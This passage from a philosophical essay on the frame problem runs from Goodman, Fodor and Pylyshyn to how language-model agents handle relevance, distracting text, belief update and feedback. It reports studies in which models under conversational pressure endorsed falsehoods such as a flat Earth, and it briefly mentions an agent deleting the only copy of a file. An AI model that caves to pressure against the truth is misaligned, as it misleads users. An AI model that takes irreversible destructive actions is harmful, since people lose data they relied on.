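The remaining question is why a robot should track temperatures and not fridgeons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a puzzle about induction by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In the puzzle, a thing is "grue" if it is green before some chosen future date or blue after it. Every emerald anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, so past experience seems to support predicting that emeralds will be blue after that date just as well as predicting that they will be green. Everyone expects them to stay green, but the observations alone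 don't justify preferring "green" to "grue". Similarly, the rule that most things stay the same is useful only to a reasoner who already has a sensible set of properties.

Sperber and Wilson have a good explanation of why fridgeons are not worth tracking. Nothing further follows from the conclusion that a particle is a fridgeon. But if you learn that some food has been in the fridge, you can infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and draw further conclusions from those. A mind that favours concepts with many consequences will therefore ignore fridgeons. Sperber and Wilson admit that astrology also has many consequences, so they add that cognition mostly helps living things by giving them roughly true theories, which allow them some control over their surroundings.

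This explains what makes a concept good better than it explains how people find good ones. Evolution can't have given anyone the concept of a refrigerator, so people must have learned which facts about refrigerators are worth tracking. They have to find those facts without first trying all the useless alternatives, which is a version of the relevance problem.

### Where Pylyshyn stood

Fodor and Pylyshyn both held that thinking consists largely of computation over sentence-like representations, and that much of perception is independent of what a person believes. Fodor's term "encapsulated" is closely related to Pylyshyn's "cognitively impenetrable", but Fodor's describes the information a process can use, while Pylyshyn's describes how behaviour responds when beliefs or goals change. Fodor refers readers to Pylyshyn when he warns against confusing the claim that perception involves inference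 with the claim that it can draw on everything a person knows.

Pylyshyn and Fodor also agreed that general reasoning is open to any belief. In Pylyshyn's example of the book that John had promised to Fred, a single unexpected belief changes how readers understand a sentence. His remark that the knowledge needed for such cases goes on "without limit" comes close to saying that understanding language is isotropic, Fodor's word for this openness. But these examples concern particular beliefs that change an answer, so they don't address Fodor's further claim that belief depends on properties of the whole system, such as simplicity.

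Fodor and Pylyshyn differed most clearly in what they inferred about computation. Fodor wrote in 1983 that if someone like Dreyfus asked why a digital computer should be able to simulate global thinking, "the answering silence would be deafening". Four years later, in his Toronto talk, Pylyshyn defended computers against the charge that they are too rigid to model the mind. He had also advised against giving up symbolic structures too early in his 1978 chapter. He does not draw Fodor's pessimistic conclusion in either text or in the abstract of his 1996 introduction.

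In a 1978 note, Pylyshyn expressed a low opinion of human planning. This anticipates the critics' main objection, since Fodor's puzzle is most baffling if people do bring all the relevant facts to bear. But neither the note nor Pylyshyn's appeal to Turing fully answers Fodor, because nobody had specified a procedure by which people find the facts they do use.

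## Does the problem arise for large language models and AI agents?

As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These agents are large language models that can use tools, such as search or a program that runs code. To fix a bug in a large program, an agent may have to find the few relevant files among thousands and keep track of the effects of its own changes. So even if the frame problem survives in some form, it does not stop machines from acting competently.

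The logical frame problem mostly doesn't arise for large language models and AI agents, because they don't have to prove what an action leaves unchanged. Engineers train a language model to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in large amounts of text. The model stores what it learns in numerical weights, and nobody gives it an axiom that moving an object doesn't change its colour. The problems of relevance and belief update are harder to dismiss.

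### Attention as a way of finding what matters

Language models handle relevance through a mechanism called *attention*. The model represents each token in its *context*, the text it is currently working on, as a long list of numbers. From each list it computes three others, called a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it compares i's query with the key of each token j, which gives a score zᵢⱼ. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, set out the next two steps, in which the model turns the scores into weights and uses the weights to add up the values:

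αᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(zᵢₗ)

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

The attention weights add up to 1, so a high score for one token leaves less weight for the others. In the podcast episode *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (Carroll, 2026), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Chandra Sripada described attention as a graded if-then rule that adds the value to the extent that the key matches the query.

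In Pylyshyn's sentence about the book that John gave to Fred, a language model's representation of "he" can depend on both the words "finished reading" and a remark many pages earlier that John had promised Fred the book as a reward. Any token in the context can affect how the model processes any later one, which is close to what Fodor meant by isotropic reasoning.

Dennett wanted a system that ignores most of what it knows without going through it. Standard attention instead compares every pair of tokens in the context, so 1,000 tokens require a million comparisons and 100,000 require ten billion (about half as many if each token is compared only with earlier ones). Dennett's robot R2D1 also inspected each item before discarding it, and the bomb went off. But each comparison in attention only multiplies two lists of numbers, and computer chips can do a great many of these multiplications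 at once.

Something similar applies to what the model learned in training. Sripada explained to Carroll that the other main component of a transformer, the standard design for language models, contains most of the weights. It too compares the current state with stored patterns and adds something for each match. So going through everything one knows can be feasible if each comparison takes little enough computation, although R2D1's story makes it look hopeless. But this only compares items one by one, and checking every combination of beliefs remains infeasible, as Cherniak's calculation showed.

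Comparisons that take little computation are useful only if relevant items get the high scores, and training brings this about. When the model predicts a token badly, the training procedure slightly adjusts the weights, including those that produce queries and keys, so matches that help prediction become stronger. Language models show how learning can produce the well-organised memory that Sperber and Wilson relied on, though people may acquire theirs differently.

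Attention can weigh only what is in the context, and a company's entire code or a user's old emails may not fit, so something else has to choose what goes in. The search for bananas and mandolins needed a person to supply the words, but agents now choose their own search terms. An agent that reads an error message about a missing date can search the code for functions that handle dates, read the results and search again with better terms. This solves much of the puzzle, because the terms come from the model's learned associations. It doesn't help when nothing in the context suggests the right search. If the fault comes from a decision in an email that nobody has mentioned, the agent may have no reason to look at the emails.

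### When irrelevant text gets in

Searches also bring back text that doesn't help. Gao and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by giving models a question, one passage with the answer, and enough other passages to reach lengths of up to 128,000 tokens. Some of these were filler about the grass being green. Others were *hard distractors*, Wikipedia passages on the right topic that didn't contain the answer. Accuracy fell steeply when hard distractors replaced the first tenth of the filler, and much less after that. In one test, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total drop in accuracy came in that first tenth.

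The attention formula explains this. In an illustration by Gao and colleagues, the useful passage gets a score of 9, a hard distractor 8 and a piece of filler 1. With a hundred pieces of filler, the useful passage gets about 97% of the attention, because exp(9) is about 8,100 and a hundred times exp(1) is only about 270. Replacing ten pieces of filler with hard distractors cuts the useful passage's share to about 21%, and replacing the other ninety lowers it by only about another 19 percentage points. The researchers also measured actual scores in Llama-3.1-8B and calculated that a token in a hard distractor competed for attention about 340 times as strongly as a token of filler.

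For the same reason, removing some of the distractors afterwards does little good. Gao and colleagues cut contexts from 131,000 tokens to 47,000 and saw nearly the same improvement whether they removed hard distractors or random passages. Removing hard distractors made a clear difference only when almost none were left. Avoiding distraction therefore depends mostly on selecting the right material before it enters the context.

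An irrelevant sentence in the prompt can lower a language model's score for the correct answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and measure the model's score for "Berlin". Adding "Germany's capital city is Berlin" at the start raised the score by 4.8. Adding "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently" lowered it by 2.3, nearly as much as the 2.6 drop from falsely stating that the capital is Munich. If the other scores stay the same, a drop of 2.3 cuts the odds of "Berlin" to about a tenth of what they were.

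The parts of the network that pick out answers from the context mostly ignored unrelated text. Kukreja and colleagues traced some of the interference to a few other attention units, or *heads*, which shifted part of their attention from the question to the added sentence and gave less support to the right answer. Blocking about ten of these heads (roughly 1% of a model's heads) from attending to the added text restored an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks.

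A longer prompt can by itself worsen a language model's performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that two small models did worse as blank space in the prompt increased, although GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 kept perfect scores on one of the tasks.

Most of these experiments used small open-weight models, so they are better evidence of how attention can go wrong than of how often the best agents fail. They also point to a different failure from that of Dennett's robots R1D1 and R2D1, which ran out of time. A language model answers on time, but information it should have ignored may make its answer worse.

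### Keeping beliefs up to date

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested 13 models on the frame problem. Each model plays a guide in a city where ten things are going on, including a broken-down car, mimosa in bloom and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. The model has to say which facts matter for a walk to the library and suggest a route, then allow for a closed path near the café and a further trip by train to a museum. GPT-4o graded the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o itself 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The small open models averaged between 0 and 28.

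These scores are weak evidence that any model has solved the problem. Oka used a single prompt with five trials per model, and the grader was one of the models under test. The prompt includes no map, so nobody can check whether a route is right. It also lists the ten facts and asks which ones the model can ignore, so the model has much less to work out for itself than Dennett's robots did. The day-long software tasks are better evidence, because the agent has to find the facts itself and people can check whether the finished program works.

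Good updating also means keeping a belief when there is no evidence against it. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* with five facts, including that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4. They subjected models to 20 turns of pressure that offered no evidence against the fact. Some turns appealed to friendship and trust. Others argued that a model only reflects patterns in its training data and so cannot be sure of anything. The tests covered eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, with five runs for each fact. Every model gave way at least once, either by endorsing a falsehood or by suspending judgement. Some of the newer models resisted the appeals to friendship but gave in to the arguments about knowledge.

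The test finds failures easily because a single lapse in five runs counts. Sokol and colleagues also didn't try the script on people, some of whom might say they agree that the Earth is flat to end the conversation. But one of their transcripts shows that a model can do one part of belief update well and another badly. GPT-4o should not have accepted that the Earth is flat, but once it had, it revised the consequences well, working out that ships would fade into the haze instead of dipping below the horizon and that the sun would circle overhead.

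More capable models seem to be better at judging how far to change a belief. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran and colleagues (2025) tested models from five families against Bayes' theorem, the rule for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. The larger and more capable models followed it more consistently, but this comparison between models doesn't show how close the best ones come to following it exactly.

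All these tests put the new information in the context. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, so they still encode facts from training after the world has changed. Researchers can edit the weights to replace one fact, but they then face Dennett's 1978 question of what else should change with it. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such edits carry over to statements that the new fact implies. An agent can often avoid this difficulty by looking up current facts and adding them to its context.

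### Acting with feedback

Pylyshyn argued in 1978 that acting is easier than planning because the environment produces the consequences, so the agent doesn't have to work them out. He wasn't writing about software agents, but the contrast fits them well. Suppose an agent renames a function in a large program. If it only plans the change, it has to work out every place that uses the old name. If it makes the change and runs the program's tests, the error messages will identify many of those places. The agent doesn't need to know about them beforehand, just as Pylyshyn's robot could move a spoon without knowing that it was in the cup.

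Sripada gave Carroll an example of why this makes a system robust. A programmer can give a tea-making robot a fixed list of steps, or rules such as "if the water is cold, boil it" that it applies to whatever it finds. If someone drops ice cubes into the kettle, the robot with rules boils the water again, even though its programmer never thought of ice.

Designers of robots that use language models build in feedback for similar reasons. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes a system called Inner Monologue, in which verbal reports from the environment repeatedly update the robot's beliefs. *L3M+P* (2025) treats updating the robot's record of the world and planning as separate problems. The record is a graph of objects and their relations, so the system has to work out which entries a new report changes, much as the older robots did. These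 designs suggest that engineers find feedback valuable, but we can't infer from them how much worse the same robots would do planning without it.

Feedback has limits. Tests catch only the faults they check for, and feedback comes too late if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a file.

### What could Pylyshyn have replied?

Pylyshyn died in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and left no known comment on large language models. But his earlier work suggests what he might have said about them. He held models of the mind to a standard he called *strong equivalence*. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. For strong equivalence, they must also use the same step-by-step procedure, built from the same basic operations. A child who remembers that six sevens are 42 and a child who adds up six sevens are only weakly equivalent. By this standard,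 an agent's success in finding the right file doesn't show how a human programmer finds it.

*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained further on over ten million choices by people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. However, it often fits people's choices even when the task instructions are missing or misleading, so it doesn't seem to use what the instructions mean. Richardson and colleagues nevertheless call Pylyshyn's standard neither attainable nor desirable for AI, because brains and computers don't need to work the same way. That seems right for engineering, but Pylyshyn wanted to explain the human mind, and for that purpose it matters how the system gets its answer.

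Sripada thinks that language models and people are more alike than this suggests. He told Carroll that both favour the first and last words of a list and have trouble with sentences like "The horse raced past the barn fell". His laboratory told a small model, Gemma 2B, that a crayon was red, gave it a rule that swapped the colour names, and asked for the crayon's colour. The researchers found separate pathways for the automatic answer and for the rule. Making the rule very long weakened the model's ability to follow it, as it would for a person. Sripada, who was a student at Rutgers when Fodor was there, used to say that we would probably never find out how deliberate reasoning works, but he now thinks that was wrong.

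This is the right kind of evidence for strong equivalence, because it concerns errors and internal steps as well as correct answers. But it doesn't show how people come to think of a distant belief that matters. Models also differ from people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that the wording of a topic affected how far some models' simulated participants changed their beliefs, but had no significant effect on how far real people changed theirs. Models also need perhaps a thousand times as much text as a child to become fluent, which Sripada himself calls an embarrassment for his position.

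Pylyshyn could also have appealed to the argument against neural networks that he and Fodor published in 1988. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property *systematicity*. Symbol systems explain it because they represent the first sentence as a structure, such as I(a, b, c), whose parts they can rearrange. A network could in principle represent one sentence and not the other. As *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) explains, the argument doesn't assume that people can think infinitely many thoughts, only that the abilities they do have are connected in this way. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks could at best describe the machinery on which a symbolic mind runs.

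Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, argue that nobody has met this challenge. They retested a transformer that Lake and Baroni had trained on invented languages, in which "fep" might mean a coloured disc and "blicket" might mean "repeat the last thing three times". The model did poorly on rules only slightly different from those in its training, and often behaved unsystematically even on familiar kinds of problem. They add that even perfect behaviour would not show that the challenge had been met. A network could store four sentences as a list, which wouldn't explain why everyone who understands one of the sentences understands all four.

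Their experiment is weak evidence about large language models, which learn from far more varied material. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) judges that the gap between networks and people is "smaller than ever before", and notes that people also depart from strict symbolic rules. Symbols do not guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an argument by Aizawa that a mind could build its thoughts out of parts without being able to recombine those parts. For example, a designer could write a symbolic language whose grammar allows only "Ann" as the subject of "introduces".

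The 1988 argument also doesn't address relevance. It recommends symbol structures, but the frame problem arose in systems that had them, and learned networks have since made much more progress on identifying what is relevant. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still say that a successful network must implement a symbol system. Good performance alone can't refute that, so the answer depends on what researchers find inside the networks.

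Others have argued that the problem was never only about computation. Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, compares using relevant information to controlling body temperature, which depends on many mechanisms that compensate for one another as conditions change. On this view, the ability to use relevant information belongs to the whole agent, including its body and surroundings. Miracchi's example is the rule that you should bring a gift if a colleague invites you to dinner. The invitation might be an email or a spoken remark, and the gift might be wine or a toy for your colleague's child. If the colleague is also a close friend, the same words might be a request for advice on how to invite someone else. Miracchi concludes that no formal procedure can capture the rule, and that purely computational systems will imitate such abilities only under tightly controlled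 conditions.

Language models have made that prediction hard to defend, because they handle requests in almost any wording and on a huge range of subjects. The idea that the whole agent matters has held up better, since a coding agent's competence depends partly on its search tool, the tests it can run and the files it can reread. But Miracchi expected real progress to come from robots that gradually learn to deal with the physical world, whereas the agents that finish a day's work by themselves work in software.
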